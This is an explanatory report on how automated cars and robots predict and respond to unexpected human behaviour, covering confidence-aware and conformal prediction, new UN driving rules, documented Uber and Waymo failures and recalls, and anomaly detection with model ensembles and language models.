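RSS applies the same limits to a pedestrian however strangely she has been behaving. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that becomes more cautious when a person's movements no longer match its model's predictions. The robot treats $\beta$, the measure of consistency in the noisy-rational model, as a measure of how well its model explains what the person is doing. $\beta$ can be low even when she is acting rationally, because she may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

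The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values of $\beta$. It updates these probabilities after each movement it observes, the same way a planner updates its belief about a pedestrian's intention.

Suppose $\beta$ can only be 10 or 0.05, and the robot starts with a 90% probability that it is 10. The model gives a value of 0 to the person walking straight towards her known destination and −1 to her stepping sideways. She steps sideways about once in 22,000 times if $\beta$ is 10, and about 49% of the time if it is 0.05. The robot therefore initially gives a sideways step a probability of about 5%. After she takes one, the probability that $\beta$ is 10 falls to less than 0.1%, and the predicted probability of another sideways step rises to about 49%. Her predicted positions spread out, so the robot keeps further away. Older observations gradually lose their influence,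 so the robot can regain confidence in the model when she walks towards her destination again.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with a small drone. In one setup, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that kept updating $\beta$ almost always stayed at a safe distance. Drones with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer to people and took longer to reach their destination. In another setup, people walked to a destination that wasn't in the model. All three versions kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. When the model was correct, updating didn't make the drone less safe or slower.

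The drone rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1%. This estimate combined the forecast of the person's movement with a strict limit, calculated using reachability analysis, on how far the drone could stray from its planned path. Reachability analysis suits this task well because engineers know how a drone's motors work and what it can physically do.

The 1% limit is less strict than it appears. To save time, the software uses the highest collision probability at any moment as the probability for the whole trip. It would therefore accept a plan with a 0.8% risk at each of five moments, even though the total risk would be 3.9% if those risks were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method underestimates the risk, but they expect frequent replanning to correct the error before a collision. They add that risks at neighbouring moments are usually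 related, which makes the error smaller than in this example.

The main difficulty for a car is that its confidence in the model falls only after a person has moved unexpectedly. If the woman at the kerb stands still, as the model predicts, $\beta$ stays high. If she then runs into the road, the car's confidence falls at once, but the car may already be too close to stop. Low confidence also spreads the forecast only over movements that the model contains. The drone's model assumed that people either stood still or walked at about 1 m/s. Its forecast for two seconds ahead therefore covers a circle 2 metres in radius, but somebody running at 3 m/s could be 6 metres away by then.

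The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot. This was reasonable for a small drone moving at 0.25 m/s, but pedestrians constantly react to cars. Researchers are still developing the method, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) proposes a faster way to do the calculations.

### Conformal prediction

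Conformal prediction doesn't require a correct model of people. It uses a record of how wrong a predictor has been in the past. For each recorded pedestrian, engineers measure the greatest distance between her predicted and actual positions during the forecast. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and choose the one at position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded errors, $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 errors and a 5% chance of failure, $k$ is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the planner draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position and keeps the car outside it. The next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of staying within these circles.

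This works because of how the next pedestrian's error ranks when it is added to the 999 old ones. If nothing distinguishes her from the earlier pedestrians, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. A bad predictor makes the circles larger but doesn't change that probability.

The argument requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. A new school next to the van would break this assumption, because the new cases would include many more children than the old recordings.

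The 95% is also an average across all pedestrians. If a tenth of pedestrians are children, the circles could cover 99% of adults but only 59% of children and still reach 95% overall. A car that needs to be especially careful around children should therefore have separately calibrated circles for them.

Guaranteeing a very low risk takes many recordings. With 999 recorded errors, a 99.9% guarantee uses the largest one. A 99.99% guarantee would need the 1,000th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the formula makes the radius infinite and the car can't go anywhere. Engineers would need at least 9,999 recordings to get a finite radius at that level.

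### When people react to the car

Exchangeability also fails when people react to how the car drives. Suppose the 999 errors come from a car that always slowed down early. Engineers use them to calculate the circles for a new planner, which passes pedestrians faster and closer. People now hesitate or hurry differently, so the old errors no longer show how wrong the predictions are likely to be. Engineers can record new errors, but these change the circles and therefore how the car drives, so people's behaviour changes again. Börve and colleagues criticise earlier guarantees of this kind for ignoring such interactions.

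*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The predicted circles were meant to contain her 90% of the time, but with a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, they almost never did. This doesn't mean that the car hit her, because she was moving away from it. A real pedestrian might freeze or step forward instead.

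Their repair works in rounds:

1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe however the car drives.
2. Run the current plan many times (1,000 in this simulation) and use the errors to calculate a new radius $q$.
3. Add a margin for how much people might change their behaviour when the car changes its plan.
4. Make a new plan with the larger radius, and repeat.

In symbols, the next radius is

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + L\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

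where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the two plans and $L$ limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the car's plan. The radius settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within the circles about as often as the researchers intended. Recalculating the radius each round without the margin worked eventually, but in the early rounds the circles almost never contained her.

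The researchers also tested the method on simulated drones. The first radius was 8 metres, while the radius calculated from the recorded errors was about 1.3 metres. The method cautiously reduced the radius to 3.8 metres in the next round and reached about 1 metre by the fifth. In this test, even the methods without a margin avoided every collision. The drones had trained together, unlike a car and the pedestrians around it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that because the drones had trained with the same goal of avoiding collisions, the others hardly changed their behaviour when one changed its plan.

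The weak point is $L$, because a person's path may change suddenly when the car's plan changes very little. In the gap acceptance model described earlier, a pedestrian with a critical gap of 6.2 seconds waits if the car is 6.1 seconds away and crosses if it is 6.3 seconds away. If slowing by 0.2 m/s is enough to make her cross, and she ends up 5 metres from where she would have been, $L$ must be at least 25 metres for each m/s of change. The margin would then be so large that the car could hardly change its plan. If engineers choose a smaller $L$, the guarantee no longer covers her.

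Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalculate the radius repeatedly, but they aim for a point where it stops changing. They prove that this happens if each change causes a smaller one in the next round. For example, a 10-centimetre change in the radius might affect people's behaviour enough to change the next radius by 5 centimetres, and the one after that by 2.5. In simulations with two and three vehicles or robots, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. The method depends on people responding consistently from round to round. If pedestrians gradually learn that the car always stops and begin to take shorter gaps, the radius may have to keep changing.

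Other changes, such as the new school, have nothing to do with the car. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, combine conformal prediction with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates realistic data. They enlarge the safety regions to allow for differences between the network's data and reality, and report that in simulation the method remained safe under several kinds of change. But somebody still has to estimate how large those differences could be, and a network that has only learned to generate people walking is little help with someone climbing out of a van window.

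### What counts as reasonably foreseeable?

No useful guarantee covers everything people could do, so somebody has to decide which behaviour a car must be ready for. Engineers and regulators often call this behaviour "reasonably foreseeable". The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about such behaviour that safety models for automated driving should include in common traffic situations. For example, a model may need to assume how hard the car in front could brake. The standard doesn't set numerical values for these assumptions.

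The value of the guarantee depends largely on those numbers. If a manufacturer using RSS treats braking at 8 m/s² as the foreseeable maximum, its cars can follow 5 metres closer than if it chooses 10. A driver with good tyres on a dry road may be able to brake harder than 8. Classifying such braking as unforeseeable would make a resulting crash easier to excuse but wouldn't prevent it.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone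 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single numerical pass mark. Manufacturers must instead make a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

Requiring a self-driving car to match a competent driver could be stricter than requiring it to avoid blame. A competent driver slows down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, even though a child who may follow it has no right of way. But nobody expects a competent driver to anticipate every strange thing a person might do, so this standard doesn't cover all human actions either.

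The rules exist in two identical versions because countries belong to different international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept cars approved by other members without further checks. The United States, Canada and China supported the version under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require members to accept each other's approvals. A UN official said he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM reported that they would take effect about a month after adoption.

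Manufacturers will also have to monitor their cars on the road and report how they perform. If a person does something nobody foresaw, later versions of the software can account for it.

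## Which human actions have automated cars misread?

In the cases that American investigators and regulators have documented in most detail, the person usually did something familiar rather than unforeseeable, such as crossing a road between junctions or stopping traffic with a raised hand, and the software handled it badly.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled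 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
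| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane aimed to travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated that object as stationary.

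Whenever the classification changed, Uber's software also discarded the woman's past positions. A single position doesn't give a speed or direction, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software still assumed the wrong goal, predicting that she would continue along the lane when she was walking across it. The belief formula at the start of this report avoids the problem of lost history by calculating each new belief from the old one.

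Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had consistently tracked that person as a pedestrian.

A correct prediction would have left enough time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was still about 50 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

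The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay also gave the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow down gently in that case, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

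Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard when the software recognised the emergency, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour instead of 39.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards her phone, including most of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures, the pedestrian's decision to cross while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight.

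Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. So the people running the tests had foreseen such crossings, but the software's model largely left them out. The software also perceived a common sight incorrectly, which made the omission worse.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions, account for people crossing anywhere and brake immediately in an emergency. In the company's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation covered only that crash, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle a different one.

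### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds in. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses and then drove past while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

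Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way.

The software's model allowed for both a bus driver stopping for children and one trying to get past. It gave too much weight to the second possibility, so the error was mainly a misjudged probability. But the car's goals were also at fault, because the software prioritized moving out of the way over staying where it was. Waymo's correction reversed that priority.

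Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the school district in Austin, Texas, told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. Drivers can leave a stop sign as soon as the road is clear, but they have to wait behind a school bus even when the road looks clear.

The first known incident caused by this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then carried on. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about one car, which NHTSA said had come out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but said there had been no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November.

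On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed another stopped school bus. This time the car first stopped correctly. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the human staff who help driverless cars from a distance. An employee in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

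The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the question came after other vehicles had passed the bus. Six vehicles passed it in total, including the Waymo. The drivers who passed the bus made it look as though its signals were off. Other drivers' behaviour can therefore be misleading, even though it was a useful clue in the earlier example, where a driver braking in the next lane suggested that a pedestrian might be hidden from view.

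Suppose a planner starts with a 95% probability that a bus's signals are on. In its model, 5% of drivers pass a bus with its signals on, and 90% pass one with its signals off. After one driver passes, the probability that the signals are on falls to 51%. After a second passes, it falls to about 6%. These numbers are made up, and Waymo's software may not work this way, but the error is realistic. The calculation treats the two drivers as independent evidence, when the second may have passed only because the first did.

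Many human drivers pass stopped school buses too. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 violations a year in the Austin district, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district put cameras on its buses. Waymo had 19 incidents, but its cars make up a small share of Austin's traffic, so a fair comparison would need to count how many stopped buses each group met.

### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

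At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the collision. NHTSA first understood that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, but camera footage later showed that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and hurried across between it and the car in front. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that the Waymo was travelling at 17 miles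 per hour, braked, and hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway", School Bus Fleet reports. The company also claims, based on a model of how an attentive human driver would respond, that such a driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour, harder than its own car did.

A simple version of this calculation shows what the result depends on. If a child appears at distance $D$, and a driver travelling at speed $v_0$ takes time $\rho$ to respond and then brakes at rate $b$, the speed at impact $v_i$ is given by

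$$v_i^2 = v_0^2 - 2b\,(D - v_0\rho)$$

Suppose the driver starts at the Waymo's 17 miles per hour, responds in 0.8 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver hits the child at 14 miles per hour, the child must have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. The driver covers 6.1 of those metres before starting to brake. Software that responds faster has more room to brake, so it hits the child more slowly or not at all.

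The comparison changes if the human driver started out slower. At 12 miles per hour, with the same response time and braking, a driver needs 6.3 metres to stop and ends up about a metre short of the child. The slower driver also stops in time if the assumed response time is half a second or a full second. This is only a rough calculation, because a slower car would also have been further back when she stepped out.

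A benchmark that starts the human driver at the car's own speed tests how well the car reacts, but not whether it should have been going that fast. NHTSA is investigating that question, including whether the car obeyed the posted speed limits and showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars might well have slowed down before anyone ran out.

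The girl's appearance was an uncertain outcome, since nobody could know that a child would step out of that particular car at that moment. But a child was much more likely to do so there than on an ordinary street, and the automated car may have underestimated that chance. The example of the new school beside the parked van involves the same problem, although here the school was not new and the girl's car had just stopped outside it.

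Waymo had a similar collision in San Francisco in February 2024. A cyclist following a large truck through a junction turned left into the car's path. According to Spectrum News' *Waymo self-driving car hits bicyclist in San Francisco* (2024), the company said that its car braked heavily when the cyclist became fully visible but couldn't avoid the collision, and that the cyclist had only minor scratches. Nothing in that account suggests a special reason to expect a cyclist there, so slowing down beforehand would have been harder to justify than it was outside the school.

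### An officer's hand signal

A police officer directing traffic can overrule lights, signs and the usual priority rules. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 that Waymo reported in recall filing 26E087. Officers were directing traffic at a junction, and one signalled the Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

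A Waymo crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same collision. It happened in Austin in May, after a police officer directing traffic sent the other car into a junction. The Waymo was moving at 8 miles per hour. Both cars needed towing, but Waymo reported no injuries.

The car had recognised the signal but wrongly stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Similarly, in the earlier simulation, software stopped allowing for a hidden pedestrian because the sensors hadn't detected one. In both cases, the software treated the lack of an observation as evidence, although the sensors had no view of the place that mattered.

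A planner can avoid this by including the officer's last instruction in its description of the state. The instruction then remains in force until the officer changes it or leaves, even if a bus drives between the car and the officer. Leaving it out is a gap in the model that was easy to foresee, because people often lose sight of a traffic officer and most of them wait.

Waymo first showed in early 2019 that its cars could follow a police officer's signals. Futurism's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Flummoxed by Construction Worker's Hand Signals* adds that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD later found that Waymo's emergency services programme met industry standards, including for hand signals. The article also describes a Waymo that did not turn left for a construction worker who was waving an arm and pointing a stop sign at it. The worker's signal was more ambiguous than a police officer's,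 and stopping by mistake was safer than turning when the worker wanted the car to stop.

### A rolling roadblock

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to pass them. An officer steered his patrol car into its path, and the Waymo then stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

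In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one after moving to California. But he slowed down and stayed behind, because he obviously wasn't meant to pass a police car that was swerving with its lights on.

Waymo's car may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. Its model may have had no category for a moving roadblock, which would make the traffic break the closest of these cases to something unfamiliar. Or the model may have had that category, and the software misjudged what the officers were doing. The published accounts don't establish which explanation is correct.

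Either way, the car hadn't encountered a traffic break before, though the people who built it would have known about the technique, since the highway patrol uses it regularly and Waymo has its headquarters in California. Hogan hadn't seen one before either, but he managed because he had a general idea of why police officers put on their lights and block a road, so he didn't need a specific rule about traffic breaks.

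### Closed freeway lanes

Road crews close lanes with cones and signs to keep traffic away from the people working there, but Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into these lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 of these incidents in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

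In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through a construction zone. Slade recalled construction signs and flashing lights, and said the car sped up (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

Waymo gave two causes. In some incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, even though such zones are well known. In others it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that moves between the cones to avoid a hazard on its other side has detected that hazard correctly but given too little weight to the people in the closed lane. Some incidents may have involved both causes.

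Waymo started updating its cars on 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one.

The incidents resumed in October. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the car that had tried to pass the traffic break. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states. This was its second such pause since it began offering freeway rides in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars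 Waymo from driving on freeways*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes (number 26E086) and one for hand signals. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo had already finished the hand-signal update on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes at the end of the month.

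### Was any of this unforeseeable?

All of these kinds of action were foreseeable. People cross roads between junctions, children run out near schools, and police officers direct traffic. The companies had often prepared for the situation that went wrong. Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers, and Waymo's cars normally stopped for school buses and could follow hand signals.

The exact combinations were harder to foresee. An engineer who thinks of an officer's signal may not think of a lorry driving in front of the officer at the wrong moment, or of a junction that looks clear just then. McCarthy's rowboat example has the same problem, because somebody can always think of another condition. But a planner doesn't need a separate rule for every vehicle that might block its view. A general rule that people and instructions still exist when the car can't see them would cover all these combinations.

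Most of these failures resemble KataGo's blunders in Go more than McCarthy's sea monster, an example of something a model leaves out entirely. KataGo could represent the ring of stones that defeated it but evaluated it badly. Waymo's software could likewise represent school buses and construction zones, but it gave something else too much weight.

Conflicting goals contributed to several cases. Waymo wanted its cars to wait for school buses and keep out of their way, and to avoid both construction zones and other hazards on the freeway. Uber wanted its car to brake in emergencies but not for false alarms. Each goal is sensible, but the failures came from how the software ranked them in a particular scene, which a better camera wouldn't fix.

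These cases probably understate how often cars encounter something strange. Regulators investigate and companies issue recalls mainly when a problem is serious or keeps happening, and problems that keep happening usually involve common situations. A bizarre event that confuses one car for a minute may never appear in a public document. Police1 mentions one unusual event, in which a Waymo drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

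The list is also of little use for comparing Waymo with its competitors. The Los Angeles Times calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, and a company with more driverless cars on the road will have more failures to investigate.

### When a problem returns after a fix

Two of Waymo's problems came back after the company had corrected them.

| Problem | Correction | Later incidents |
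|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update finished on 17 November 2025 | 12 and 14 January and 25 March 2026, among others |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Changes to operations after the April incidents | Seven cars on 18 May 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Software update finished on 29 June 2026 | Eleven incidents from 1 October to 9 November 2026 |

Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the 25 March incident, which also happened in Austin. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November into whether the school-bus update had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

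Similar incidents can recur even if the original correction worked, because they can have different causes. The first school-bus recall concerned cars that moved off because they calculated that they were blocking the bus. On 12 January the car moved off because a person gave it the wrong answer. The two failures look identical to a bystander, but correcting one does not prevent the other.

The freeway figures are harder to excuse. Waymo reported 13 entries into construction zones in 38 days in its July filing, and 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days in its November filing. Its fleet grew by about 16% between the two filings, and it added freeway service in Austin in September, so the rate per mile may have fallen somewhat. The counts are also small and clustered, with seven of the 13 spring incidents on one day and five on another.

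Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a badly marked closure, the next is likely to misread it too. Seven human drivers would probably not all make the same mistake there, because they differ in experience and attention. The school-bus fault reached thousands of cars through one software release. Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

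But each correction can also cause new failures. The school-bus fault began when Waymo changed how its cars predicted other people's intentions, presumably to improve those predictions. Giving construction zones more weight could likewise make a car brake on an open freeway because of a few stray cones. Engineers therefore have to check each update against situations that the cars used to handle well.

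The surest short-term remedy is to keep the cars out of situations they misread. The Austin school district asked Waymo not to operate during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. California's regulator made that decision for Waymo on freeways, banning its driverless cars until the company shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". Waymo can directly test how its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but nobody can write a complete list of the other situations.

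## What can a car do when it does not understand a situation?

When a driverless car's software can't interpret a situation, the car has to detect that the scene is unfamiliar, work out what is happening, and avoid harming anyone in the meantime. A car can do one of these well and still fail at the others. It might stop safely without identifying why the road is blocked, or detect immediately that something is odd and then do the wrong thing.

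### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

A neural network trained to drive will produce a trajectory for any scene, even one that is nothing like its training data. Engineers can look for such scenes by training several networks on the same task and comparing their trajectories. These are usually similar on familiar roads, because the networks all learned from similar examples, but tend to differ in unfamiliar scenes, for which the networks had no examples.

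Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested this idea in the driving simulator CARLA. Each of their networks $q_k$ gives any plan $y$ for a scene $x$ a score, which is the logarithm of how likely an expert driver would be to follow that plan. The disagreement is the variance of these scores:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

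Suppose three networks score a sharp left turn at −1, −1 and −20, and a gentle curve at −4, −5 and −4. The scores vary far more for the sharp turn (variance about 80) than for the curve (about 0.2). A car that relied on the first network alone would turn sharply. One version of Filos and colleagues' planner ranks plans by their lowest score, so it chooses the curve. Another version ranks them by average score and also chooses the curve here.

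The networks learned from recordings of CARLA's autopilot in one simulated town, then drove in places with features the town lacked. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

| Test scenes | Best earlier method | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that aren't right angles | 74% | 87% | 84% |
| Hills | 70% | 88% | 98% |
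| Roundabouts | 20% | 42% | 38% |
| Busy town | 65% | 63% | 65% |

The new planner helped a lot on hills but still failed at most roundabouts. It brought no improvement in the busy town, although the best earlier method there had the advantage of exact information about the scene from the simulator.

Noticing trouble was easier than getting out of it. Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that had ended in a crash and checked how much their models disagreed four seconds beforehand. The disagreement gave a useful warning, but an earlier method's own confidence did not. They also built a version that asks an expert to take over when disagreement is high, then learns from what the expert does. It succeeded more often with more demonstrations, but it needed many of them and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. A driverless car has no expert at the wheel to provide these demonstrations.

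Most of what was new in these tests was the shape of the road. A car can also watch for people who move in ways it did not predict, as the confidence-aware drone described earlier did, but it gets that warning only after they have moved.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings have the same gaps. If every traffic light in the recordings was working and fixed to a pole, all the networks may learn to obey any traffic light. They will then agree, wrongly, that the car should obey a traffic light lying on the back of a lorry.

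A Tesla's driver-assistance software once detected a stream of traffic lights that were really cargo on the truck ahead. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies. Each object is familiar and the software identifies it correctly, but the objects around it change its meaning. Another example is a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

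Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these scenes in CARLA and added some with an unexpected object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions. The researchers then tested three monitors meant to raise an alarm. The first used a language model. The second, SCOD, estimated how uncertain the object detector was, given its training data. The third measured how different the image looked from images of ordinary driving.

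| Monitor | Odd scenes caught | False alarms | Object-detection errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% |
| Detector's uncertainty (SCOD) | 30% | 7% | 80% |
| Visual difference | 48% | 21% | 39% |

The final column comes from a separate test on ordinary scenes, in which all three monitors had false alarm rates between 42% and 55%.

SCOD missed most of the odd scenes because a clear picture of a stop sign produces little uncertainty in the object detector. The language model had the opposite weakness and missed nearly all the detector's mistakes, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

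### Using language models to interpret odd scenes

A language model is trained on text about lorries, billboards and elephants, so it may be able to explain a scene that the driving data never included. In Elhafsi and colleagues' system, an object detector turned a camera image into a written description twice a second. A language model, text-davinci-003, then checked the description for anything that might confuse the car.

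The scoring was generous because a single alarm while the odd object was in view counted as a success. Chance alarms don't explain the result, though, because the visual monitor raised false alarms at almost the same rate but caught about half as many scenes.

False alarms were still a serious problem. At ordinary traffic lights, the language model raised one in 46% of its checks, or nearly once a second. A car that stopped for each of them would struggle to get through a junction. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every odd scene and false alarms fell to 8%.

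Language models have improved greatly since then, but a car also needs the answer in time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work between a fast stage and a slow one:

1. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers. Software compares these with stored lists from ordinary operation and raises an alarm if nothing similar is on file. This runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough to carry on board.
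2. After an alarm, a larger model reasons about whether the scene is dangerous and which fallback to use.
3. While the larger model works, the planner keeps every fallback possible, usually by slowing down.

The fast stage depends on how it measures similarity. A flock of birds swarming around an aircraft is dangerous, but its description resembles that of a single harmless bird. The alarm threshold is also hard to set. In tests on written scenes, Sinha and colleagues set it so that 5% of ordinary scenes would exceed it. At 20 checks a second, that would average one false alarm every second.

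In the slow stage, GPT-4 reasoned about unusual scenes for a simulated air taxi. It chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones.

The planning stage resembles the branching plans described earlier, but here the car is waiting for the language model's answer. In 500 simulated drone flights, the full system always reached the landing place that the language model had chosen. A planner that did not account for the model's delay reached it 23% of the time. These figures do not measure whether the model's choice was right.

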